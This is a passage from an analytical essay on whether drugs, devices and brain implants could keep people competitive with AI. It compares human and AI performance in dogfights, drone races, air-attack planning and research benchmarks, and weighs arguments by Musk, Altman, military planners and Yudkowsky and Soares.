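DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the larger CX717 trial, also tried to help soldiers spot distant threats with its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. A camera covered a wide area, and software flagged anything suspicious. A person wearing a cap of electrodes then viewed the flagged images in rapid succession. The brain produces a characteristic electrical wave about a third of a second after someone sees something important, and the system kept the images that triggered it.

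In results DARPA announced in 2012, the camera and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. When a person wearing the cap was added, there were five an hour, and the system recognized 91% of the targets. A person could therefore greatly improve the results of the software of the time, but the announcement did not compare the cap with the same person pressing a button, so these figures do not show how much the cap added. DARPA planned to pass the technology to an Army laboratory, but no public record shows that it reached ordinary units. Image-recognition software has also improved greatly since 2012, so a person may now have less to correct.

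The Restoring Active Memory program, which began in 2013, aimed to build an implant for service members with brain injuries. Researchers tested stimulation on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One team used each patient's brain activity to predict when they were about to fail to memorize a word, and stimulated the brain at those moments. This raised recall by about 15% in 25 patients. Another team recorded the pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, when patients remembered correctly, and then stimulated the brain with that pattern. Memory improved by 35% to 37%, but in only eight people. The program did not produce a device for general medical or military use. Because the patients often had poor memory, the results do not show that an implant would improve a healthy analyst's memory.

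Targeted Neuroplasticity Training was more relevant to healthy people. From 2017, DARPA paid research teams to stimulate nerves while people learned languages, marksmanship and similar skills, with the goal of improving learning by at least 30%. In one of the clearest published results, 36 English speakers learned to distinguish Mandarin tones. Those who received weak stimulation of the vagus nerve's branch in the ear during the easier tones classified tones about 13% better than those who received none, and reached their best performance in half the time. Stimulation during the harder tones did not help. This is an enhancement beyond baseline, but each group had only about a dozen people and the study tested one narrow skill. The armed forces do not appear to have adopted the method for training.

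DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology program, which funded six teams from 2019, had the aim closest to competing with machines. It sought an interface that able-bodied service members could use without surgery, for example to control several drones. The device would have to read and write 16 separate channels in a piece of brain the size of a small pea, within 50 milliseconds. In one of the most striking published results, researchers altered fruit flies' genes so that certain nerve cells responded to a magnetic field, and the flies spread their wings less than a second after the field came on. No team has published a device that meets DARPA's targets in people, and nothing from the program reached military use.

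### Counting bits

Engineers measure a connection by its bit rate, the amount of information it carries per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to identify one item among 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Typing shows how the calculation works. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each character might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and a character carries only about one bit on average. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, therefore estimate the typist's rate as

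2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second by the same method. A bit rate is meaningful only if the method is given, because different methods produce different results. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites a rate for speech of about 39 bits per second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words.

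The table shows the results of the typing formula for people with and without implants. All the implant users were paralyzed or had lost the ability to speak clearly.

| Person and method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant user, imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant user, imagined typing (BrainGate, 2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Able-bodied person, phone keyboard | 27 | 2.3 |
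| Implant user, imagined typing (Neuralink, 2026) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant user, attempted speech (Stanford, 2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Implant user, attempted speech (San Francisco, 2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Able-bodied fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Able-bodied speaker | 160 | 13 |

The BrainGate and phone figures come from Live in the Future, which also gives an error rate of 1.6% for the implant user. The two speech systems of 2023 were faster but got about a quarter of the words wrong, so the table overstates their performance.

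### What implants have done for patients

Accuracy has since improved a great deal. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles. He used a speech implant for about 3,800 hours over two years without researchers present, and was able to work full time. The implant is a major benefit to someone losing his speech, but healthy people can already do the same thing by talking.

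Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). They controlled cursors, and one also used a robotic arm to feed himself. In its speech trial, the company aims for 140 words a minute, close to the speed of natural conversation.

In October 2026 Neuralink said that a participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second (SecurityLab, *Рекорд мозга*, 2026). By the company's figures, able-bodied people typically reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. No other implant has come as close to a claim of enhancement, and iXBT's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться»* (2026) put the speed above that of healthy people.

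Cursor scores follow a different formula from the one for typing. In a common version of the test, the user selects squares on a grid, and

bits/s = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 would take about 69 net correct selections a minute. The target is equally likely to be any square, so there is no deduction for predictability as there is in English. This is why Neuralink's participants can score above 10 with a cursor but only about 3 when they type 40 words a minute.

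The comparison with healthy people is also unfair because it sets one participant's record against typical mouse users. Even so, the record is only 13% above the top of the able-bodied range. Some of the speed may come from software. iXBT reports that Neuralink trained its decoder on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that the cursor can now jump. If the software partly guesses where the user wants to go, similar help might speed up an ordinary mouse.

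Devices that need no surgery are far slower than implants. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a headband reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 to 6 for a mouse. The mouse's rate was well below Neuralink's 8 to 10 because the test was different.

Paradromics (2026), another implant company, announced in September that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used its device to speak in real time, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. The company advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that figure comes from preclinical work, not from a person choosing what to say.

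Merge Labs, which is backed by OpenAI and was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has shown much less. In January 2026 its founders told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, that they were exploring ultrasound to detect brain activity, with proteins to strengthen the signal. They presented no results in people. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence.

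### Ten bits per second

An implant can help a paralyzed person because their brain has more to express than their body can convey. Whether it could also help a healthy person depends on how large that gap is for them. Zheng and Meister argue that it is very small, because people act, perceive and think at only about 10 bits per second.

Their estimate draws on very different activities. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a record-holder who inspected it for 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second (65 / 5.5). The record for memorizing binary digits is equivalent to 5 bits per second, and the record for memorizing a deck of cards to 18. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10.

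The senses collect about a billion bits per second, mostly through the eyes, and the brain keeps roughly one bit in every 100 million. Zheng and Meister link this slow rate to people thinking about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

If Zheng and Meister are right, most of the capacity of a faster connection between brain and computer would go unused. Suppose someone needs 20 seconds to work out what to ask a computer and 10 seconds to type it. Even an instant connection would only cut the total from 30 seconds to 20. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more to say than one can express the "Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, slow enough for a telephone to handle.

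They make the same argument about information going into the brain. Retinal implants are designed to send raw images to the brain, but the patients who received them remained legally blind. A computer that recognizes the objects in a room and names them aloud needs to send only a few bits, and the user doesn't need surgery.

### Objections to the estimate

The figure of 10 bits per second is less precise than it sounds. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested and cites other estimates of 40 to 52 for conscious processing. Even if the true limit were 50, a perfect connection would be about four times as fast as talking, by the method that gives speech 13 bits per second, which would be useful but would not put people on the same scale as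 computers.

A different objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious signals that keep people upright and moving, although he considered the case for conscious tasks "airtight". Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, shows how large those signals could be in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Fourteen groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and updated ten times a second, would take

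14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This is an overestimate, because a joint's current position largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later. A fast connection might still help a person steer a robot body, but it would not help someone reason as quickly as an AI system, because posture doesn't limit reasoning. Angle draws a conclusion close to Zheng and Meister's, although his company promotes the idea of high data rates. He thinks the mind limits the body, which undermines the hope that a better connection would let people exceed their limits.

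The most serious gap is that nearly all the measurements rely on bodily actions, such as typing or speech. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain, where these tests would not detect it. Speedcubing is some evidence against this, because competitors take in the cube about as fast as they later turn it. But they also have to hold it in memory, which may be what slows them down. Only an implant that read thoughts before they became words or movements could settle the question.

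Jiang nevertheless doubts that such an implant would make people many times faster. More electrodes record more brain activity, but much of that activity consists of words the person considered and rejected, or movements they prepared and canceled. A system that sent all of it would send things the person had not decided to say. If the person had to approve each item, the system could go no faster than they could decide. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that engineering may not be able to get around the limit.

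A system could still make good use of brain signals without anyone approving them first, as DARPA's threat detector did. Such a system might detect that an operator is tired or has just recognized a mistake. That could make a machine more responsive to its user, but it would not make the user think faster.

Bit rates are also a poor measure of a message's value. As Jiang points out, people can convey a lot in a few words because the listener already knows so much. This is increasingly true when the listener is a computer. The instruction "rewrite the payroll software" has fewer than 30 characters, or about 30 bits, but could keep an AI agent working for days. A perfect implant would let a person give that instruction about two seconds faster.

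## Contests between people and AI, and how fast each improves

How much people would have to improve to keep up with AI depends on how well AI already performs and how quickly it is improving. Direct contests are the simplest way to measure the gap between them. The most relevant contests for armed forces have been in flying and planning.

### From simulated dogfights to real jets

On August 20, 2020, an AI built by Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot, call sign Banger, had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours and had recently finished the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. He survived longer with each round but never hit the AI's aircraft.

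The rules favored the AI. The two sides could use only guns, which made the contest a test of close-range maneuvering. Banger had trained under rules that forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and restrict how they line up a gun attack, but the AI did not have to follow them. The AI also had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). DARPA's program manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, warned that the AI might have been exploiting a quirk of the simulator (The Next Web, 2020).

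AI has since flown real fighters. In May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles per hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In April 2026 AI agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Real sensor data are incomplete and noisy, so these flights partly answer the objection about perfect information. They don't show that the AI would beat a good pilot, because intercepting a target in a test is easier than defeating someone who is trying to win.

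In 2020 Javorsek estimated that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat fighter. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16, with a pilot on board who could switch between human and AI control. That summer an uncrewed US fighter fired a real air-to-air missile (Udinmwen, 2026, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*). By September the uncrewed YFQ-44A had flown alongside crewed F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). These were all tests, so Javorsek's estimate may still be about right.

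Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range and that the next step is combat beyond visual range, where fighters depend on radar and missiles. James Valpiani, the general who ran DARPA's program until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI would perform in such combat and whether people could trust it.

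### Drone races

Drone racing is a fairer test than the 2020 dogfights, because both sides fly real aircraft and nobody is on board. Human pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steer it through a series of gates.

For years people easily beat autonomous drones in races. The fastest drone at the first autonomous race, in 2016, reached 0.6 meters per second, about half of walking speed. In 2019 a professional pilot, Gabriel Kocher, flew a course in six seconds and beat the best AI of the time, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). In 2022 a drone from the University of Zurich beat champion-level pilots on an indoor track, but its developers had trained part of the system with motion capture, in which external cameras track the drone's exact position.

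The organizers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned that kind of help. *MonoRace*, by Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), describes how their team from Delft University of Technology won. Each drone had one camera and a motion sensor, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 meters wide. In the knockout rounds, the Delft drone beat three human world champions in a row.

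The Delft drone beat three champions in a row, but the heats were less one-sided than that record suggests, because none of the champions finished and in the final neither side recorded a finishing time. The drone was still clearly faster. It finished its semifinal in 16.59 seconds, about 13% less than the best human time in the tournament, 19.14 seconds. Two other AI teams lost to human pilots in the quarterfinals because their drones did not finish.

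Bahnam and colleagues found that they had to trade reliability for speed. One of their fastest controllers completed five of seven flights. Their most reliable one completed 88% of 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, slower than the best human's. A person who flew cleanly could therefore still hope to win if the AI crashed.

In the January 2026 rematch, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, in a best-of-nine final, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Kim often let the AI take an early lead and then flew steady laps. With the score at four wins each, the AI clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. A researcher on the losing team said that Kim, unlike their drone, could recover after a fall.

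A month later, *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) called the 2025 race an overlooked "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The rematch suggests that the comparison was premature. It doesn't show that people have regained a clear lead, because two equal competitors could easily finish 5–4, and Kim did not face the Delft drone.

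### Planning an air attack

The US Air Force has also compared people with software in a series of planning exercises called DASH. The task is to choose which aircraft and weapons should strike a given set of targets. In the second exercise, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The software therefore produced plans about 400 times faster.

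Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, but the Department of War (the Pentagon) says the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70% of its recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. These flaws are a reason to check the AI's plans, but they don't show that people planned better.

In the third exercise the AI was more accurate as well as faster. The best system produced plans in under a minute and 97% of them were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance, which exaggerates the gap in accuracy. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other Air Force tests in which planning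 algorithms made subtle errors. Even so, the difference in speed is far too large for any known drug to close. A stimulant that made the planners in the second exercise 20% faster would have cut their time from 16 minutes to about 13, while the AI took eight seconds.

### Which of the machine's advantages augmentation touches

AI wins these contests for several reasons, and augmentation affects some of them much more than others.

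Reaction time is the most obvious difference between them. The Delft drone's controller could change its motor commands every 2 milliseconds, and its camera supplied a new image every 11 milliseconds. The rested student pilots in the Belgian modafinil trial took 322 milliseconds on average to respond to a signal. At its top speed of 28 meters per second, the drone travels about 30 centimeters between images and 9 meters in 322 milliseconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the drone's computer also needs time to interpret each image, and human racers learn the course and anticipate its turns. But modafinil never made the students more than 4 milliseconds faster than when they were rested, and the drone travels only 11 centimeters in that time.

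AI has beaten human pilots without the advantage of tolerating higher acceleration. In the 2020 dogfights, the AI stayed within the limits of a real F-16, and in drone racing the human pilots sit on the ground, where the drone's acceleration doesn't affect them. This advantage will matter more when designers build fighters that turn harder than a person on board could survive, even in an anti-G suit.

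Drugs help mainly by reducing fatigue, and fatigue probably decided none of these contests. The dogfights and races were short, and nothing suggests that the human competitors had gone without sleep. A drug that eliminated tiredness would have helped Banger little. On a 17-hour bomber mission, fatigue would make the machine's advantage much larger, and stimulants would offset some of it.

An AI also has no life to lose. Air forces make pilots keep 500 feet apart because collisions kill people, and the AI gained an advantage by flying closer than that. Commanders could relax the rule in a war without augmenting anyone. Amphetamine might make a pilot bolder, but it would not make a collision less deadly.

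Finally, software is easy to copy. The Delft controller is a neural network with three layers of only 64 neurons each, small enough to run on the drone's own flight computer. An army can make a thousand copies of its best controller almost at once, but it must find and train each champion pilot individually, and each would also need their own pills, suit or implant. Nerve stimulation that speeds up learning comes closest to easing this problem, but the evidence for it comes from small trials of narrow skills.

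### Freelance work and AI research

Flying and planning under fixed rules suit software well, so they could give a misleading picture of work in general. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of tasks. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as that of the professionals whom clients paid to do them.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, a more than sixteenfold rise in about 13 months. The score can't keep rising at that rate, because one more doubling would bring it to about 83%. Professionals still did better work on nearly three projects in five, down from 39 in 40 in 2025.

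The index shows how often AI matches people but not how far ahead either side is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that gap for one kind of skilled work, choosing experiments in AI research. The test has eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The researcher, human or AI, proposes an experiment, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one advanced AI chip.

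Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the AI needed

The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a given score divided by the AI's time to reach the same score, so if the expert needed 40 hours and the AI needed 20, it is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, mostly for salary.

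Only a few of the 24 experts worked on each problem, so calling this a win over the best of 24 would slightly overstate it. The experts also could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which many researchers would now do. But Opus 5.5 had a far smaller budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn think it could do much better if it spent as much as the experts.

### What a human gain would be worth

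From 2023 to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best AI models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three. If that continued, and if a human gain could be put on the same scale, the time AI would need to match the gain would be

months = 3.0 × log₂(g)

where g is the factor by which people improve. For a single gain of 20%, g is 1.2, and the answer is 0.79 months, or about 24 days. For a tenfold gain it is about ten months.

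The rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of each model's final result, regardless of computing time. By that measure, AI performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration. The table shows how long AI would take to match a human gain at each rate.

| Human gain | Doubling every 3.0 months | Doubling every 14.6 months |
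|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 days | 3.8 months |
| Twofold | 3 months | 14.6 months |
| Tenfold | 10 months | 4 years |

A tenfold gain in thinking would keep people ahead for long enough to matter at the slower rate, but nothing in the military record comes close to that. A 20% gain would be gone within four months at either rate, so people would need another gain of that size every few weeks or months to stay level.

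These times also assume that people and AI start out equal, but in TasteVal Opus 5.5 starts ahead. If experts became 20% more efficient, its multiplier would fall from 2.3 to 1.9, which is still well ahead. The experts would take the lead only if its multiplier before that gain were near the bottom of its plausible range, at 1.15, and they would keep the lead for less than a week at the faster rate.

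AI developers can also buy gains of a similar size. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38% and the cost rose by 53%. The estimate is uncertain, and the true gain could be zero. If the estimate is right, a change of settings achieved more than the hypothetical 20% enhancement without risking anyone's health.

### Why the scales differ and the trend may not last

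No trial has measured how a drug or device affects the compute multiplier, and the effect could be quite different from what the usual measures suggest. Caffeine helps tired soldiers notice more signals, but we can't tell from this whether they would choose better experiments. A drug that let a researcher work through the night would not by itself raise the multiplier, which is based on computing time, not hours awake. Such a drug could even lower the multiplier. In the knapsack trial, volunteers on stimulants made more moves and gained less from each. A researcher who behaved the same way would use up the computing budget on poorly chosen experiments.

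The three-month doubling time is also a weak basis for a forecast. It rests on less than a year of results, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.7 to 5.0 months. AI would match the 20% gain in 14 days at the shorter doubling time and 40 days at the longer one. Unlike most real research problems, each TasteVal problem has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Progress so far has come mostly from better tuning and combining known methods, and it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

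Drone racing shows that rapid improvement can slow. The top speed of autonomous racers rose from 0.6 meters per second in 2016 to about 22 in 2022, doubling roughly every 14 months, but had reached only 28 by 2025. These speeds are not strictly comparable because tracks and hardware changed, but a racing drone can't keep doubling its speed inside a hall 100 meters long. AI had already caught up with human pilots by the time progress slowed.

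The trend could also speed up. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that AI companies may not yet be training their models specifically to choose good experiments.

Human augmentation has no comparable trend in healthy people. Air forces have used stimulants in much the same way since 1942. Exoskeletons have improved more, but they can never save more than 100% of the energy used in walking.

Brain implants are the exception. The best published speed for communicating through one rose from 18 words a minute in 2021 to 78 in 2023, doubling about every 11 months. Part of the jump came from decoding speech instead of handwriting. More importantly, fast progress toward normal speech doesn't show how fast implants could improve beyond it. Even if Neuralink's cursor record counts as a 13% gain over healthy people, AI would gain as much in about 16 days at TasteVal's recent rate.

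### Where people still lead

People still have some advantages. Human racers can fly through gates of an unfamiliar shape without training, while the Delft system relies on the gates being rectangular. It also could not detect other drones. In a race against three other AI drones in 2025, it flew into one that it was about to lap and came third. When four AI drones raced together in 2026, only one finished. These weaknesses matter more in combat than in racing, because combat involves many aircraft and few fixed gates.

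In TasteVal, the strongest human experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. They first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version of the model that set the Remote Labor Index record, rarely repeated an experiment. Models are improving only slowly at predicting how an experiment will turn out. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction until October 2030. Experts also remain better at judging research proposals.

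TasteVal gives little support to the common claim that originality is a further human advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions, as well as the human experts' submissions, and found no component in either group that was new to the published literature. Most of the experts had combined existing methods, and only 8% had substantially modified one. The experts had little time, and the problems may not have required invention, so people could still be more original over months or years. TasteVal does not test that, or the choice of which problems are worth solving.

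## Arguments about whether augmentation could keep pace

If AI keeps improving at anything like its recent rate, a one-time gain in human performance will not keep people level with it for long. Elon Musk and Sam Altman think joining people to AI would change the nature of the competition. Military planners often use similar language, but they are mostly worried about other countries' armies.

### Musk's case for a faster connection

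Musk explained his reasons for building brain implants in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, starting with how slowly people communicate. A day has 86,400 seconds, and he reckons that nobody communicates that many bits in a day, so a person's average output is below one bit per second. He says an AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, so waiting for a person to finish a sentence would be "like talking to a tree".

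Musk regards slow human output as a safety problem. He argues that an AI that wanted to serve people would struggle to learn what they need, much as a person struggles to tell what would make a plant happy. He thinks implants could raise human output by a factor of a thousand to a million, and that this would make it easier to align AI with "collective human will". He says only that the idea may help, and that it is not a panacea.

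On this view, people would not have to outthink AI. Musk compares people and AI to the brain's limbic system and cortex. The cortex does the planning, but it spends much of its effort satisfying desires that come from the older and simpler limbic system. In his analogy, computers already form a third layer, and a benign AI might serve people as the cortex serves the limbic system.

This argument is about control more than competitiveness, and its main weakness is that a faster connection would not give an AI the motive to do what people want. It would help an AI that already had that motive but lacked information about their wishes. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and depend on each other to survive, but an AI has no such tie to its users.

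The connection might also have little to transmit if Zheng and Meister are right that people think at only about 10 bits per second. Even Musk concedes that having to put a thought into a few words forces people to work out what matters, and that with more capacity they would probably just be wordier.

His timetable looks very optimistic. In 2024 he suggested that implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. Neuralink's cursor record in October 2026 was 11.32 bits per second. To reach a megabit per second by August 2029, that rate would have to double about every two months for almost three years.

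### Altman's merge

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman argues that people should merge with AI to avoid a conflict with it. He expects people to build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and he thinks two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concludes that people and AI should become one team, and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Without a merge, he thinks humanity may be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

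Altman's idea of a merge is very broad. It could mean electrodes in the brain or just becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media. By that standard, someone who follows a chatbot's advice all day has merged with it but is no better able to match or overrule it. His own examples suggest that people could merge with machines in this sense while losing control of them. He wrote that phones "control us and tell us what to do when", and that he had become addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop.

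Merging more closely with AI through implants might not keep people competitive. If the AI part did nearly all the useful thinking, an employer or an army could get the same work more cheaply from the AI alone. Altman's argument shows why people might want to be on the same team as AI, but it doesn't show why the AI, or whoever owns it, would need them.

His more recent statements are milder. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar. In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this statement with his 2017 post. When OpenAI invested in his company Merge Labs, it described brain interfaces as a more direct way for people to express what they want from AI. That would make them a better input device, which is much less than a merger of humans and AI.

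Musk has kept closer to his original aim. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that he still presents Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. Both men founded companies that would profit if the public believed them. That is a reason to check their forecasts against results, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

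### Rivalry with other armies

The 2021 UK Ministry of Defence study, produced with German defence planners, predicts that the winners of future wars will be those who best combine people and machines. It raises the concern that machines are outpacing people, but it proposes using augmentation to help people work with machines, not race against them. For example, according to the study, brain interfaces linked to machine-learning software could make decisions faster and better.

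They argue that the matter is urgent because countries may have to adopt augmentation or lose influence, prosperity and security to those that do. The UK's Strategic Command (2021) similarly warned in a blog post that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare.

Joel Mozer, then chief scientist of the US Space Force, made the American case for augmentation in April 2021. He announced an "age of human augmentation" and said the country had to embrace it "lest we fall behind our strategic competitors", according to SpaceWar's *US must embrace human augmentation or fall behind competitors* (2021). He expected combinations of people and machines to produce superhuman capabilities within a decade. He wanted people to keep the tasks he thought they did best, such as judging ethical questions and handling ambiguity.

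The most detailed recent case for augmentation is *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. *Augmentation Nation* argues that the United States should treat augmentation as a defense priority on a par with cyber warfare or space. Davis and colleagues say the US leads in the underlying science, but its agencies don't coordinate their work and no single body is responsible for taking a technology from the laboratory to the field. By contrast, they say, China's armed forces, universities and biotechnology companies work under one national plan, with looser ethical limits. They think this could make China the leading innovator in biological enhancement by 2030. They consider Russia less advanced but more willing to use risky drugs.

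Augmentation has to achieve much less to give soldiers an edge over a rival army than to keep people competitive with AI. Soldiers compete with other soldiers, who have the same biology, so a modest gain could matter when two sides are nearly equal. But if both sides adopt the same enhancement, the advantage cancels out and neither is any closer to matching AI. Enhanced American troops would also be competing with AI if rivals responded to them with more autonomous weapons, as Davis and colleagues warn they might.

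The military record gives only limited support to these warnings. Davis and colleagues suggest that a pill that kept troops alert for 48 hours would let a unit keep going without rotating people out to rest. Stimulants keep tired people awake, but the benefit may fade within that time. Much of the brief's material on China concerns research and intentions, and it identifies no enhanced Chinese unit in service. Armed forces have also banned or abandoned several enhancements, which casts doubt on the UK planners' claim that augmentation is "inevitable".

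### Cyborg horses

The most direct argument that augmentation could not keep pace comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle. But they argue that engineers would build racing cars well before such a horse, even if they had started on the horse up to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

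Yudkowsky and Soares also think Musk underestimates what a useful implant would have to do. Screens already deliver information to the brain, and the visual system is very good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and neuroscientists are far from understanding how the brain stores them. Even if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI might control a million at ten thousand times the speed.

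The comparison with horses is more convincing about competitiveness than about control. People still design AI, pass the laws that govern it and decide how much of it to build, whereas horses had no such influence over cars.

The argument also assumes that AI will not stop improving at around the human level. Google DeepMind makes the same assumption, which it calls "no human ceiling", in its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It reasons that nothing fundamental in current methods seems to limit AI to what people can do, so developers should prepare for systems that exceed human ability. If AI did level off near the best human performance, a large enough enhancement might let people catch up and stay level. Without a ceiling, each enhancement only delays the point at which people fall behind.

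This was a planning assumption in 2025, not a finding, but events since then have made it look more reasonable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain".

### Does biology change too slowly?

Stimulants do little more for soldiers now than they did in the Second World War, which strongly supports the view that human biology improves slowly. Exoskeletons and implants have improved faster, but engineers improved only the devices, not the people using them. An implant can get better every year until the brain limits what it can do.

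A trait can change slowly and still be far from its biological limit. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021), a review of how well genes predict human traits, describes an experiment in which breeders have selected corn for high oil content since the late nineteenth century. After more than 100 generations, the oil content is still rising. Corn produces a new generation every year, but 100 human generations of 25 years each would take 2,500 years. The military record can't show how much selection or gene editing could change people, because armies have not tried either.

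### One person at a time

Critics also point out that each person needs separate augmentation, while software can be copied. How much this matters depends on the method. Pills are easy to distribute, as the Second World War and the Gulf War showed. If an effective pill for improving thinking existed, an army could give it to all its analysts within weeks.

The difficulty is greater where engineers have to tune a device to each wearer, as with the Harvard exosuit. Implants are an extreme case because they require surgery. In 2024 Musk hoped ten people would have implants by the end of the year, but Neuralink reported only 12 participants in September 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

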